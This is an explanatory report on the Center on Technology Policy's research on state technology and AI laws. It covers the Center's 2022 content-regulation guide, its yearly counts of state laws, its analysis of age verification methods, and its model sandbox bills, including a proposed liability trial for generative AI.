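# The UNC Center on Technology Policy's Research on State Technology and AI Laws

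## The Center and its 2022 guide for state lawmakers

The Center on Technology Policy is a university research group that studies how American states regulate technology companies and advises state legislators. It began at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC) and is now based at New York University (NYU). Its first major publication was about online speech, and it has since worked on children's safety online, political advertising and artificial intelligence. It also publishes a yearly survey of the technology laws that states enact. Much of American AI law comes from the states. In *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) counted 159 state AI laws from 2025 alone.

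### The people and the move to New York

The Center opened on April 21, 2022, inside UNC's School of Information and Library Science, according to UNC-Chapel Hill's *New Carolina center to craft public policy for a better internet*. Matt Perault, a lawyer, directed it from the start. He had been a director of public policy and head of global policy development at Facebook, where he worked on issues from antitrust to human rights. He had then moved to Duke University to run its new Center on Science & Technology Policy, which was meant to build closer ties between the university and technology communities, according to Duke Initiative for Science & Society's *Duke Launches Center to Explore Science and Technology Policy*.

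J. Scott Babwah Brennen, who led the UNC center's work on online expression, had a more academic background. According to the biographies in the center's *About the Center on Technology Policy*, he earned a doctorate at UNC's journalism school in 2018, researched misinformation at Oxford, and then worked at Perault's center at Duke. He and Perault had therefore worked together before the UNC center launched.

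The Center wanted legislators to use its work. "We're not an advocacy organization," Perault told Chapelboro, a Chapel Hill news site, a month after the Center launched. He added that they were not lobbyists either, but wanted to take part in the policy process and supply frameworks for it.

The work moved to NYU sometime in 2024. *Experimenting with experimentation* (Brennen and Perault, 2024), published on January 30, still gave UNC as their affiliation. On December 12, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics published the third edition of the yearly survey, *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024). Pluribus News credited the survey jointly to that center and to an NYU Center on Tech Policy (*Lawmakers passed 200+ tech laws in '24, report finds*, 2024). Brennen directs the NYU Center on Tech Policy, according to Tech Policy Press (*Scott Babwah Brennen*). Perault is a fellow there,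 though his main job is now at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, *Matt Perault*).

There appears to be no public account of why or exactly when the work moved to another university. It is also unclear what became of the UNC center. Its homepage, *Our Mission*, still describes the mission in the present tense and has no notice of a move or closure.

### What federal law leaves to the states

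Federal law limits how states can regulate online speech. Under the Constitution, it overrides state laws that conflict with it, a principle called preemption. Courts sometimes have to infer that Congress meant to displace state law, but for online platforms Congress said so explicitly in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. It also protects platforms that remove objectionable material in good faith, and it rules out liability under any state law inconsistent with these protections. If someone posts a defamatory review of a restaurant, for example, the owner can sue the reviewer but generally not the website, and a state legislature can't change that by passing a law that makes the website liable.

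Even if Congress repealed Section 230, the First Amendment would still limit how states can regulate content moderation. It restrains governments, including state governments, but not private companies. A platform may therefore delete a lawful post, but a state that orders the platform to keep it up may be interfering with the platform's editorial choices. In 2021, Florida barred large platforms from banning political candidates, and Texas barred them from removing posts because of the viewpoint expressed. Federal district judges blocked both laws before the end of the year.

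States kept trying because Congress was not acting. Introducing a podcast interview with Brennen and Perault, Lawfare wrote that everyone in Washington seems to agree that technology regulation should change, but it never does. Axios, in *States' next tech target*, attributed the inaction to general dysfunction and the parties' different priorities.

A divided Congress has to settle those differences before it can pass anything. A state often doesn't, because one party may hold a trifecta, meaning the governorship and both chambers of the legislature. In 2024, 40 states had trifectas, and NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that they passed 89 percent of that year's state technology laws. That is only somewhat more than their 80 percent share of states. Single-party control probably helps, but states without it also passed technology laws.

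The obvious drawback of leaving technology regulation to states is that companies face different rules on the same matter in different places. The think tank American Action Forum raised a fairly typical version of this concern in *Examining State Tech Policy Actions in 2021*. It welcomed states as "laboratories" for regulating new technologies, but expected state rules on privacy and content moderation to deter innovation and limit the benefits to consumers. State laws on content moderation can even have opposite aims. In *Misguided Federalism*, Chemerinsky and Chemerinsky (2024) contrasted the Florida and Texas laws with laws in New York and California that encourage platforms to moderate more, and argued that states should not regulate the moderation of national media at all.

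### Thirteen recommendations

The Center released its first guide, "Understanding, Enforcement, and Investment: Options and Opportunities for State Regulation of Online Content," on the day it opened. The guide grew out of conversations with Wendy Gooditis, a Democratic member of Virginia's House of Delegates, who had asked Brennen and Perault for feedback on writing better social media bills. Dozens of such bills were then before statehouses, though Brennen told Chapelboro that many were "not really going to go anywhere." Axios listed proposals in Ohio, Alabama and Tennessee to stop companies from removing users' legal speech, and proposals elsewhere to prohibit algorithmic curation or require transparency.

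Brennen and Perault offered 13 recommendations as options for legislators and state attorneys general. Brennen said the aim was to find measures that would make "a meaningful difference, but that are also legal." The need for measures to be legal shaped much of the guide. The measures that they and the press described publicly mostly leave platforms' moderation decisions alone and address related matters over which states have more secure authority.

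Research is the clearest example from the "understanding" group. Brennen complained that most studies of harmful content cover a whole country or a whole platform, while the harm happens "in real communities on the ground." He wanted state and local governments to help study those local effects. For example, a legislature can pay a university to study how false rumors spread through one county before an election. That doesn't involve ordering any company to publish or remove anything, so neither Section 230 nor the First Amendment is much of an obstacle.

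*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies restrict access to data that policymakers need. A state could try to compel disclosure, but that would again be legally contested. Sylvain (2026), in *Transparency as a Regulatory Duty*, calls transparency a "tricky" intervention in the United States because of the First Amendment. Research that relies on surveys, interviews and public posts is legally safe, but it may miss what a platform's algorithm did.

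Perault also promoted the regulatory sandbox, a program in which companies test new products while a state relaxes some of its rules. North Carolina had recently passed a law creating one. Such programs dealt mainly with finance, and he hoped to extend the model to content policy. The Center later developed this idea into model bills. A state can't waive federal law for the companies that take part.

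Axios summarized the "enforcement" group as strengthening enforcement against problematic content, but neither Axios nor Chapelboro singled out a specific measure. Perault's June 2021 Wired article, "To Fight Online Misinformation, Criminalize Voter Suppression," gives some idea of the approach, though its proposal is not confirmed as one of the thirteen. Such a law might survive in court where the Florida and Texas laws struggled, because Section 230 protects the platform but not the person who wrote the post. The First Amendment also leaves some room, since the Supreme Court remarked in a 2018 case about polling places that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting procedures. However, a state criminal statute does little to help prosecutors act against anonymous accounts in other countries.

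For "investment," the guide covers local news, public institutions and media literacy. These policies spend state money and impose no duties on platforms. The Center followed up with a separate brief on tax credits for local news in the United States and Canada, which appears in its *Policy Briefs & Other Writings Archives*. Tax credits suit this purpose legally because a credit that any qualifying newsroom can claim gives officials less chance to reward friendly coverage than a grant program would. Measuring how much online speech improves when a town regains its newspaper would take a long time.

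### How the legal bet turned out

Brennen and Perault expected courts to keep rejecting direct control of moderation. A month after the guide came out, the federal appeals court that covers Florida ruled largely as they had expected. It held that moderation decisions are editorial judgments and kept most of Florida's law on hold, although it let most of the disclosure requirements stand. But in September 2022 the appeals court that covers Texas upheld that state's law. For nearly two years after that ruling, a legislator could reasonably have thought the guide too cautious.

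The Supreme Court sent both cases back in July 2024 because neither appeals court had examined everything the laws might apply to. But the majority wrote that a platform curating its main feed is engaged in protected expression, and that Texas could not override those choices just to get a mix of speech it preferred. That is close to the guide's assumption. States seem to have drawn a similar lesson from the litigation. In 2024, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, they largely avoided general content moderation laws and legislated on narrower matters such as AI and children's safety. Nothing suggests that the guide caused this.

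The guide is right about the courts, but its recommendations may still be insufficient. Critics of the industry told Axios that real change would require Congress to rewrite Section 230. If they are right, the guide doesn't address the main problem. Funding media literacy classes, for example, doesn't make a platform any more liable for the harmful posts it profits from. Evelyn Douek, then a researcher at Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, was more favorable. She thought that no approach to content moderation could please everybody, and that the guide's principles were a good place to start.

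### Who paid for it

UNC-Chapel Hill named eleven funders at the launch. Seven were technology companies: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Zoom. The others were a Cisco research fund, the Knight Foundation, the Charles Koch Foundation and the Tides Foundation. The announcement gave no amounts. Several of the companies ran the platforms that the guide was about. The Center's first public event, on April 29, put Gooditis on a panel with Steve DelBianco of NetChoice, the trade group that was suing Florida and Texas and whose members include Google and Meta. But UNC Center for Media Law and Policy's *New UNC Center on Technology Policy* also lists a law professor and a speaker from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, on the panel.

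Perault also worked as a consultant. The Knight First Amendment Institute's page *Matt Perault* names his firm as Open Water Strategies. His biography on the UNC center's own site mentions the consulting but neither the firm nor its clients. This matters because the ethics statement on the same site mostly concerns gifts to the Center. The Center said there that its work was independent of its funders, that it refused money given in return for promised positions, and that it disclosed all its donors. It referred readers to the university's policies on personal conflicts of interest.

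Perault told Axios that he had sought feedback from a wide range of companies and experts, but that "funding doesn't buy output." No published criticism seems to have challenged the Center by name over its funding. But the general literature on industry money raises a difficulty for his answer. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) argues that technology companies use funding to influence which questions academics ask and to find "receptive academics who can be leveraged," neither of which requires buying a conclusion.

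The recommendations offer some evidence about whether funders influenced the guide. Taxpayers would pay for local news, media literacy and research, and a sandbox loosens rules for the companies that join it. A skeptic could fairly point out that none of this would cost Meta or Google much. But a lawyer with no funders might have produced a similar list, because federal law rules out many of the duties that would cost platforms the most.

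Perault's claim would be supported if the thirteen recommendations included measures that a state might lawfully adopt and that platforms would dislike, such as mandatory disclosure or a tax on digital advertising to pay for local news. Maryland had enacted a digital advertising tax in 2021, though not to fund local news. The absence of such measures would be weaker evidence against the claim, because in April 2022 the law on disclosure was unsettled and Maryland's tax was being challenged in court.

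Perault had written about Section 230 in Slate before the Center existed. In October 2020 he discussed addressing online speech problems "without gutting" the law, and in June 2021 he argued that reforming it could entrench the largest companies. In the same period, he criticized Facebook for banning political advertising before the 2020 election. The Center's donors are therefore unlikely to have changed his mind about Section 230, but they could have given money to the Center because they already knew his views.

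## The yearly survey of state technology laws

The Center's yearly survey first appeared in December 2022. Its totals have kept rising, from 65 laws in 2023 to 345 in 2025. States have become more active, but the Center has also widened what it counts.

### What the Center counts

The survey covers only bills that became law. Since 2024 it has sorted them into eight topics: AI, privacy, child online safety, antitrust, content moderation, taxation, data centers and cryptocurrency. The digital rights group EFF cited the 2024 edition's counts of 107 AI laws, 48 child safety laws and 28 privacy laws. In an interview with the think tank Brookings (2025), Brennen put the number of crypto laws at about 57. A law can apparently fall under more than one topic, since these four counts add up to about 240, while the total for all eight topics was 238. For example, a ban on AI-generated sexual images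 of children could reasonably count as both an AI law and a child safety law.

The survey counts every law once, regardless of how much it does. Brennen told Brookings that the AI laws of 2024 ranged from Colorado's comprehensive act to appropriations bills that fund AI programs at a state university. According to EFF, 18 of the 107 AI laws dealt with funding, including money in Nebraska to explore how AI could help people with dyslexia. The 2024 edition calls all 238 laws "technology regulation," which is a bit misleading because most data center laws, for instance, gave the industry tax breaks.

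The survey's authors count the bills themselves. Brennen and Perault wrote the first two editions at UNC. Brennen wrote the 2024 edition with Zeve Sanderson, who runs the NYU center that published it, and the 2025 edition with four colleagues. An appendix to the 2024 edition lists every bill Brennen and Sanderson tracked, so readers can check the total.

### From 65 laws to 345

The 2022 edition, *The State of State Platform Regulation*, covered only online platforms. There were few such laws. The software trade association BSA separately counted 2 in 2021 and 13 in 2022, most of them about third-party sellers on online marketplaces. The 2023 edition covered technology policy more broadly and counted 65 laws, including 23 on child safety in 13 states and 20 on AI in 15 states, according to *The state of state tech policy* (West, Perault and Brennen, 2024). The Center counted 238 laws in 46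 states in 2024 and 345 in 48 states in 2025.

Going from 65 to 238 is a rise of 266 percent, but NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reported a rise of 163 percent. The lower figure compares only the six topics that both editions covered, which a footnote in the 2024 edition lists as AI, privacy, child online safety, antitrust, content moderation and taxation. The summary that accompanied West and colleagues' podcast replaces antitrust, content moderation and taxation with broadband access, right to repair and intellectual property. The footnote is more reliable because the 163 percent figure is based on its list. That list also fits the Center's earlier work, since Perault and Brennen (2023) organized their forecasts in *U.S. States Will Dominate Tech Policy This Year and Next* around privacy, child safety, content moderation and antitrust.

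If all 65 laws from 2023 fell under the six topics covered in both years, a 163 percent rise means about 171 laws on those topics in 2024. The other 67 or so laws would have been counted only because the survey added two topics, crypto and data centers. Widening the survey would therefore account for nearly two-fifths of the apparent increase.

The 163 percent figure is fairer, but it may be low. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, so 50 legislatures met in 2023 and only 46 in 2024. The rise per legislature in session was about 186 percent. All 50 legislatures met again in 2025, so the same adjustment reduces the 45 percent rise that Brennen and colleagues reported for that year to about 33 percent.

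AI laws made up 31 percent of the total in 2023, 45 percent in 2024 and 46 percent in 2025. Their number kept growing in 2025, but no longer much faster than the number of technology laws overall. Crypto was the only topic on which states passed fewer laws than the year before.

Other organizations count far fewer AI laws. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the privacy think tank Future of Privacy Forum, tracked 210 bills in 42 states that could affect how private companies develop or use AI, and only 20 of them had passed. The Center counted 159 laws for the same year, almost eight times as many. The counts differ mostly because of scope. Future of Privacy Forum focused on measures likely to impose direct duties on companies, which would exclude a grant to a state university or a rule about a state agency's own software. Its report also came out in October, before the year was over, but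 that probably matters less, since the Center had already counted 121 AI laws by July 1, according to Brennen's *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026).

The Transparency Coalition (2025), which also tracks AI bills, reported a number in between, with 73 laws in 27 states by late October. Counts of the bills introduced in 2025 also vary. The dataset for Brookings' *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* has 385, the Transparency Coalition tracked nearly 600, and some trackers found more than 1,000.

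These numbers could all be right. A number like the 20 is a better starting point for a company's lawyer who wants to know how many new AI laws might bind the company. The Center's 159 is more useful for seeing how often legislators act on AI at all, but citing it as a measure of the burden on companies overstates that burden.

### Single-party control

Trifecta states made up 80 percent of states and passed 89 percent of the 2024 laws, but their lead over divided states is much larger when measured in laws per state. Montana, North Dakota and Texas, which had trifectas, and Nevada, which had a divided government, held no session that year. That leaves 37 trifecta states and 9 divided ones.

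| 2024 | States in session | Laws enacted (approx.) | Laws per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trifecta | 37 | 212 | 5.7 |
| Divided | 9 | 26 | 2.9 |

Trifecta states passed technology laws at about twice the rate of divided states. California accounts for some of the difference. It passed 26 laws, about as many as the nine divided states combined. But the other trifecta states still averaged 5.2 laws each.

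Perault and Brennen point out that most states also have no filibuster, so a bare majority is usually enough to pass a bill. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, wrote in its article *State of the States* (2024) that trifectas made it harder to stop or amend "problematic proposals."

The effect of single-party control could be larger than twofold, because a state can count as divided even when one party can legislate alone. Brennen mentioned his own state, North Carolina, where one party lacked the governorship but had enough votes to override a veto. The effect could also be smaller, because trifecta states may simply pass more laws on every subject. The survey doesn't compare technology laws with laws on other subjects, such as road safety, which would settle this. The gap was also narrower in the first edition, in which Perault and Brennen estimated that trifectas had produced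 80 percent of platform laws over the previous two years, when roughly three-quarters of states had one. By that estimate, trifecta states passed about 1.3 times as many laws per state as divided states.

Trifectas can't explain why the totals grew so fast, because their number barely changed while the number of laws rose sharply. There were 39 after the 2022 elections, 40 in 2024 and 38 in 2025. Brennen's other explanation fits the growth better. He told Brookings that states had learned from privacy legislation that they could step in when Congress didn't act, and then did the same on other topics.

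States may have much less capacity to carry out these laws than to pass them. The Federation of American Scientists points out that states face large challenges in implementing AI laws without the expertise found in federal agencies or big companies. A trifecta does not give a state agency the engineers it would need to audit a hiring algorithm.

### Privacy laws

A comprehensive privacy law covers personal data in general, while narrower laws cover one kind, such as fingerprints or genetic data. Most comprehensive state laws follow the Washington Privacy Act, a bill that Washington State never passed. Laws based on this model let consumers ask what data a company holds about them and opt out of certain uses, and they limit what companies can do with the data.

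Large technology companies championed the model. Brennen thought they wanted compatible state laws and were also "pretty happy" with the model's content. Under it, individuals can't sue companies for violations, and it relies more on consumers opting out than on companies getting consent first.

Five states had comprehensive privacy laws by the end of 2022, four of them on the Washington model. Seven more states passed one in 2023 (some counts add Florida as an eighth). Five of those seven were Republican-controlled, according to *The year that was in state data privacy* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Another seven states passed laws in 2024, bringing the total to 19, and the Center called the Washington model an emerging national standard.

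In 2025 no state passed a new comprehensive law. States amended the laws they had, and Brennen and colleagues now described state laws as "increasingly fragmented." Both descriptions are defensible, because the laws share a framework but had differed in detail from the start. In Texas, a company may ignore a browser's automatic opt-out signal if it can't process the signal. Tennessee gives companies a defense against enforcement if they voluntarily follow a federal privacy framework. Given these differences, "national standard" was probably too strong.

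The lull ended in 2026, when Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed comprehensive privacy laws, bringing the total to 23 states, according to CCIA (2026). Brennen and colleagues had treated 2025 as part of a general move away from comprehensive laws, but for privacy, at least, one year was too little evidence of such a move.

### Algorithmic discrimination laws

The Center expected AI regulation to spread in a similar way. In May 2024, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, signed a law that applies mainly to companies that build or use "high-risk" AI, according to Axios' *Statehouses are staying busy on tech policy* (2024). It was the first broad algorithmic discrimination law. Such laws require developers or users of automated decision systems to prevent unlawful bias, usually through assessments and notices. For example, an employer that uses software to screen job applicants might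 have to assess whether the software unfairly rejects older people, and tell applicants about it. According to Pluribus News, the 2024 edition predicted that legislators in other states would try to replicate some version of Colorado's law.

Legislators introduced dozens of these bills in 2025, but none became law. Virginia's Democratic legislature passed one, but the Republican governor vetoed it. Brennen and colleagues called the failures one of the year's "most notable and surprising" developments. They attributed the shift partly to the Trump administration's opposition to diversity, equity and inclusion programs. That explanation may be right for Republican states, but it is less convincing for Democratic ones. In 2024, before Trump returned to office, Connecticut failed to pass a bill much like Colorado's, even though Democrats controlled the legislature and the governorship.

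Industry support may be a better explanation. The privacy model spread with the backing of large companies it would regulate. Colorado's AI law had no comparable backing, and Polis signed it with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect.

Colorado has since retreated as well. Its legislators postponed the 2024 act in a special session in August 2025 and significantly reduced its scope in 2026. Brennen described 2026 as the "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's legislators are nonetheless unusually active on AI. They have introduced more than 108 AI bills since 2021 and enacted thirteen core AI laws, according to CAID, a research group at the University of Denver.

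States continued to pass narrower protections. By July 2026 they had enacted at least six new laws that restrict how health insurers use AI, including in Republican-led Iowa and Democratic-led Washington. These laws are probably easier to pass because they affect one industry and don't require legislators to agree on a general definition of algorithmic discrimination. But they don't protect people who are rejected by software that landlords or employers use.

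### The four roles

In the 2023 edition, Brennen and Perault described three roles that states take in technology policy. Trailblazers regulate first, barometers wait for guidance from the courts, and passengers follow the federal government. The 2024 edition added bulwarks, states that try to protect their policies from the Trump administration.

Brennen and colleagues loosened the definitions in 2025. A state waiting for the federal government, not just the courts, could now count as a barometer, and a state following other states could count as a passenger. The many states that copied the Washington Privacy Act had not fit any of the original roles, and the change fixed that problem. But it also made the roles harder to tell apart. For example, a state that waits for Congress to act on crypto and then does the same could be a barometer or a passenger.

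The roles don't seem to predict much that party control wouldn't. The 2024 edition forecast that Democratic states would be trailblazers on AI and crypto and bulwarks on privacy and content moderation, while Republican states would generally be passengers. Some of this happened. In 2025 Republican-led states worked to turn the administration's crypto policy into state law, and New York passed the RAISE Act, which regulates the most advanced AI models. But anyone who knew which party ran each state could have guessed as much. The 2024 edition also said that Republican states might become trailblazers if the administration failed to pass its own priorities, and that both parties would remain barometers on some issues. These exceptions make it hard to say what result would have counted against the forecast.

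The 2025 edition made bolder predictions, that states would shift into just two roles, passengers and bulwarks, and that the divide between red and blue states would deepen. On AI, the opposite happened in the first half of 2026, as the two parties increasingly legislated on the same topics. Six states with Democratic trifectas and eight with Republican ones passed laws on companion chatbots and similar products, which only California and New York had done the year before. The parties didn't cooperate more on individual bills, since the share of AI laws with sponsors from both parties stayed at about a third.

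It isn't clear whether a Republican state that regulates chatbots is a trailblazer or a passenger, since Trump's order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. The Center could test its scheme by assigning each state a role on each topic before the legislative sessions begin and then counting how often it was right.

### How the forecasts turned out

Brennen told Brookings that the authors evaluate their earlier predictions each year. The oldest set, from December 2022, is now the easiest to judge.

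Perault and Brennen expected more and more states to pass comprehensive privacy laws, and fourteen did so in the next two years. They were also right that child safety would be a major topic, but the parties didn't divide quite as they had expected. They thought Democrats would favor design standards like California's and Republicans would propose restrictions on algorithmic feeds for children. Maryland's Democrats did pass a design law in 2024, but California and New York, both run by Democrats, passed the first restrictions on addictive feeds for children.

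Their predictions about content moderation were less accurate. They expected more Republican states to consider laws like those in Texas and Florida, but by 2024 states were largely avoiding the subject. They had said, however, that a flood of such laws would depend on the Supreme Court giving states more authority, which it didn't do. On antitrust, they expected state attorneys general to keep suing technology companies and legislatures to pass new laws on app stores. The lawsuits continued, and six states joined federal regulators in major cases in 2024. Legislatures also passed app store laws, but the ones the 2025 edition highlights require age verification and have little to do with competition.

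The largest omission was AI, which was not among the four topics. OpenAI had released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, which left almost no time to react. States passed 20 AI laws in 2023, and by 2024 AI was the largest topic in the survey.

Later forecasts have a similarly mixed record. The 2025 edition correctly predicted that companion chatbots would be the most active area of state AI regulation in 2026. In January 2025, Brennen thought it very likely that states would soon require environmental or energy audits of data centers. Several such bills failed in 2025, and states did not pass a substantial set of new oversight rules until 2026.

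## Age verification and model bills for temporary trials

Most child safety laws treat minors differently from adults, so a platform can't follow them until it knows which users are minors. In 2023, Utah and Arkansas passed laws requiring social media companies to verify every user's age. In *Keeping Kids Safe Online*, Brennen and Perault (2023) examined how a company might do this and found serious drawbacks in every method. They mainly criticized legislators for requiring age checks without deciding which drawbacks to accept.

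### Four ways to check a user's age

The paper sorts age assurance methods into four groups. The simplest is self-declaration, in which the user types a birthdate. It takes seconds and reveals very little about the user, but a 12-year-old can lie. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires parental consent before a company collects data from children under 13, but a general-audience site may rely on the age a user enters, even if it is false. Critics argue that COPPA discourages these sites from checking more carefully, because its duties apply to them only once they know that a user is a child.

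A company can instead ask for a hard identifier, such as a driver's license or passport. An ID check is harder to fool, although a teenager might borrow someone else's ID. The company has to handle copies of sensitive documents, which hackers could steal. ID checks also shut out adults who have no valid ID, and Brennen and Perault point out that racial minorities, immigrants, disabled people and people with low incomes are less likely to have one. The costs also depend on how thorough the check is. A company could just scan the image, or it could ask the issuing agency whether the ID is valid and confirm that it belongs to the person who submitted it.

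With third-party attestation, a credit card company, a government identity system or the maker of the user's phone confirms the user's age. A website might then receive only confirmation that the user is over 18, and the user might not have to repeat the check on every site. But the third party has to hold the data, so one breach could expose many people. Attestation tied to a phone will also identify a child as an adult if the child is using a parent's phone.

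The last method is inference, in which software estimates a user's age from posts, behavior or a picture of their face. Most users have to do little, but the platform has to analyze everyone's data, including children's. When TikTok's chief executive described such a system to a House committee in 2023, Representative Buddy Carter interrupted him to call it "creepy."

Yoti, a British company that sells age estimation software, reported that it could usually estimate a person's age from their face to within a year or two. It also reported lower accuracy for people with darker skin in many age groups. Perault and Brennen (2023), in *To Protect Kids Online, Policymakers Must First Determine Who is a Kid*, wrote "every age group," a stronger claim than the one in their own paper a few weeks earlier. Small errors matter most near the cutoff, where a 19-year-old who looks 17 may still have to show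 an ID.

The legal risk of age verification came mainly from the burden on adults. Courts had struck down two federal laws from the 1990s that restricted indecent or harmful material online, partly because many adults won't give up their anonymity to read something lawful. By that reasoning, checking IDs is probably the riskiest method, and asking users to type their birthdate is probably the safest.

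Courts have since become more accepting of age verification, at least for pornography. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes websites check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority held that nobody has a right to see material that is obscene for minors without first proving their age. Social media laws have been harder to defend in court, since most of the material they restrict is lawful for minors too. A federal judge struck down Arkansas's law in March 2025. That August the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce a similar law while a challenge continued, but Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

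### The recommendations and the case for cost-benefit analysis

Brennen and Perault advised legislators not to prescribe a single method. They grouped their ten recommendations under balance, specificity and understanding.

For balance, they wanted a cost-benefit analysis before any method became law, and tax write-offs for small companies that pay certified vendors to check ages. They also wanted riskier features to require stricter checks. Facebook already took a similar approach, asking people for a birthdate when they signed up, though it could require an ID or a video selfie from someone who seemed too young for Facebook Dating. They admitted that a flexible rule also gives enforcers more discretion. A company that chose a light check might not learn that it was inadequate until the state sued.

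To make the rules more specific, the proposal called for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, to publish guidance on how risky different features are. The Federal Trade Commission would expand its guidance on COPPA, the children's online privacy law it enforces, and certify age assurance vendors. Regulators would also specify what data companies could collect for age checks and when they had to delete it. Certified vendors and the platforms that hired them would get protection from liability. That would encourage platforms to choose certified vendors, but it would also give them less reason to care if a vendor kept getting ages wrong.

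The recommendations for improving understanding call for age assurance sandboxes, federal research comparing the states' approaches, and data sharing by certified vendors. At least half of the ten recommendations depend on the federal government, although the center mostly advised states.

That October, *Privacy Law Needs Cost-Benefit Analysis* (Perault and Woods, 2023) made a fuller case for the first recommendation. Perault and Andrew Woods, a law professor at the University of Arizona, argued that people who want new privacy laws ignore the costs, while opponents ignore the benefits. For example, a self-driving car's sensors can reveal where people go, but a law that limits what they collect might reduce the number of lives the cars could save.

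The center's researchers suggested that the Congressional Budget Office, which already estimates how bills affect the federal budget, could also analyze the wider costs and benefits of privacy bills that pass committee. They didn't want the analysis to be decisive or mandatory, because members of Congress could then stall any bill by requesting one.

Their health care example is less convincing. During the pandemic, regulators relaxed enforcement of the federal health privacy law to expand telehealth, and Perault and Woods saw no evidence that privacy had suffered. They took this as a sign that the old balance had been wrong. But patients often don't find out when someone misuses their medical data, so a lack of evidence doesn't show much. Critics of cost-benefit analysis similarly say it undervalues things that are hard to measure. Perault and Woods acknowledged this criticism but thought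 building the analysis into lawmaking would still lead to better decisions.

### Regulatory curiosity

Regulators often lack the data they need for a good cost-benefit analysis. In *A Road Map for Tech Policy Experimentation*, Perault and Woods (2022) gave the example of privacy rules, which might help small companies compete or might entrench the largest ones. They wanted companies to share data with a trusted reviewer in return for legal protection, since a company has little reason to hand over evidence that a prosecutor could use against it.

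They also wanted trials to follow normal scientific practice, with a clear hypothesis, random assignment where possible, and replication. The FTC could, for instance, work with platforms to test different labels for online ads and then survey users to see which worked best.

In January 2024 Brennen and Perault developed this into a general approach to lawmaking, which they called "regulatory curiosity." They argued that legislators hesitate to regulate technology partly because they are uncertain what a new law will do and because a bad law is hard to repeal. For example, Congress narrowed Section 230 in 2018 to fight sex trafficking, and the change stayed on the books even though it harmed sex workers. If a law is temporary, legislators can pass it without being sure it will work, collect data while it is in force, and let it lapse if it fails.

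They hoped that the data would also help laws survive in court. In 2023 a federal judge had blocked California's child safety design law, repeatedly noting that the state lacked evidence linking its provisions to children's well-being. The Supreme Court's Texas decision has weakened the argument in the case of pornography laws, since Texas won without running a temporary trial, but the argument is still fairly strong for social media laws.

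Besides the regulatory sandbox, which relaxes existing rules for new products, Brennen and Perault described two other kinds of trial. A policy experiment tests a new rule on existing products, in a controlled setting and for a limited time. Their own proposal, the policy product trial (PPT), tests a new rule and new products together. On the same day, Perault and Brennen, in *Translating Tech Policy Experimentation Into Practice*, published four model bills for states:

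- The Combatting Online Violence Sandbox Act would let platforms test ways to reduce violent content, such as telling each other about users they had suspended for extremism.
- The Choose Your Content Moderation Act, also a sandbox, would let platforms test tools that give users more control over what they see.
- The Age Assurance Certification Experiment Act is a policy experiment. A state working group would write standards for age assurance systems and certify companies that volunteered.
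- The Generative Artificial Intelligence Liability Experiment Act is the PPT.

The bills don't quite match the accompanying essay. The essay describes two-year sandboxes, but all four bills would expire after four years. The essay also suggests that regulators would not take enforcement action over a certified age assurance product, but the age assurance bill offers a certificate without that protection.

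### How the generative AI bill would work

Suppose a company wants to test a chatbot that answers questions about local businesses. Under Perault and Brennen's bill, it would pay a nonrefundable $1,000 fee and send the state's commerce department a description of the harms the chatbot might cause and how the company would limit them. The department would have 60 days to decide, unless both sides agreed to more time, and would need approval from each agency that regulates the company's business.

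If the department approved a test, the company could run it for 12 months and ask for up to 12 more. An 11-member audit committee would monitor the program and report to the legislature each year. The company would have to give the committee an interim report within 12 months of starting and a final report within six months of finishing. The program would expire four years after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

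The new rule in this trial concerns liability for what a chatbot writes. Section 230 doesn't protect a platform from liability for content it created, even "in part." Brennen and Perault thought this would leave AI companies unprotected in many cases, because their products are designed to create content. Their proposed rule would protect an AI company unless a plaintiff could show that it was "solely responsible" for the content.

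If a user has a chatbot write a review accusing a restaurant owner of poisoning customers, the accusation came from the user. The chatbot's company isn't solely responsible for it, so the owner would probably lose a lawsuit against the company. If another user just asks who owns the restaurant and the chatbot invents a conviction for poisoning, the company probably would be solely responsible, and the owner could sue.

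Leading questions would be harder to classify. If a user asks what crimes the owner has committed and the chatbot makes one up, the user supplied only the idea that there was a crime. Brennen and Perault wanted the trial to show whether the distinction was workable and whether companies would still hold back useful products for fear of lawsuits.

But the bill as drafted might not test this rule. The "solely responsible" test appears in the bill's purpose clause and in the summary published with it, but not in the operative sections. Those sections protect the company from "any enforcement action" under the state's publisher liability, consumer protection, privacy and antitrust laws. The state normally brings enforcement actions, while the person defamed usually brings a defamation suit. The bill also requires the company to tell users that it is not immune from "civil liability for any losses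 or damages" that the product causes. So the restaurant owner could apparently sue in both cases, under the law that applied before the trial.

A court might use the purpose clause to read the protection more broadly, but the required notice supports a narrower reading. This matters because the new liability rule is what makes the bill a PPT. Without it, the bill closely resembles the two sandbox bills, which offer legal relief in almost the same words. A legislature that wanted to run the trial would need to add a section applying the test to private lawsuits and rewrite the notice to match.

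The gap could also affect the data, because a company that still faces lawsuits has good reason to be careful about what it tells the audit committee. Perault and Woods warned about this problem in 2022, but none of the four bills prevents prosecutors or plaintiffs from using the data that a temporary trial produces.

### Objections to temporary trials

Critics say sandboxes suspend laws that protect consumers. In 2019, when the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed a sandbox for financial products, 80 advocacy groups and a coalition of 21 state attorneys general objected. The Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* similarly criticizes a proposed federal AI sandbox as a mechanism for broad deregulation.

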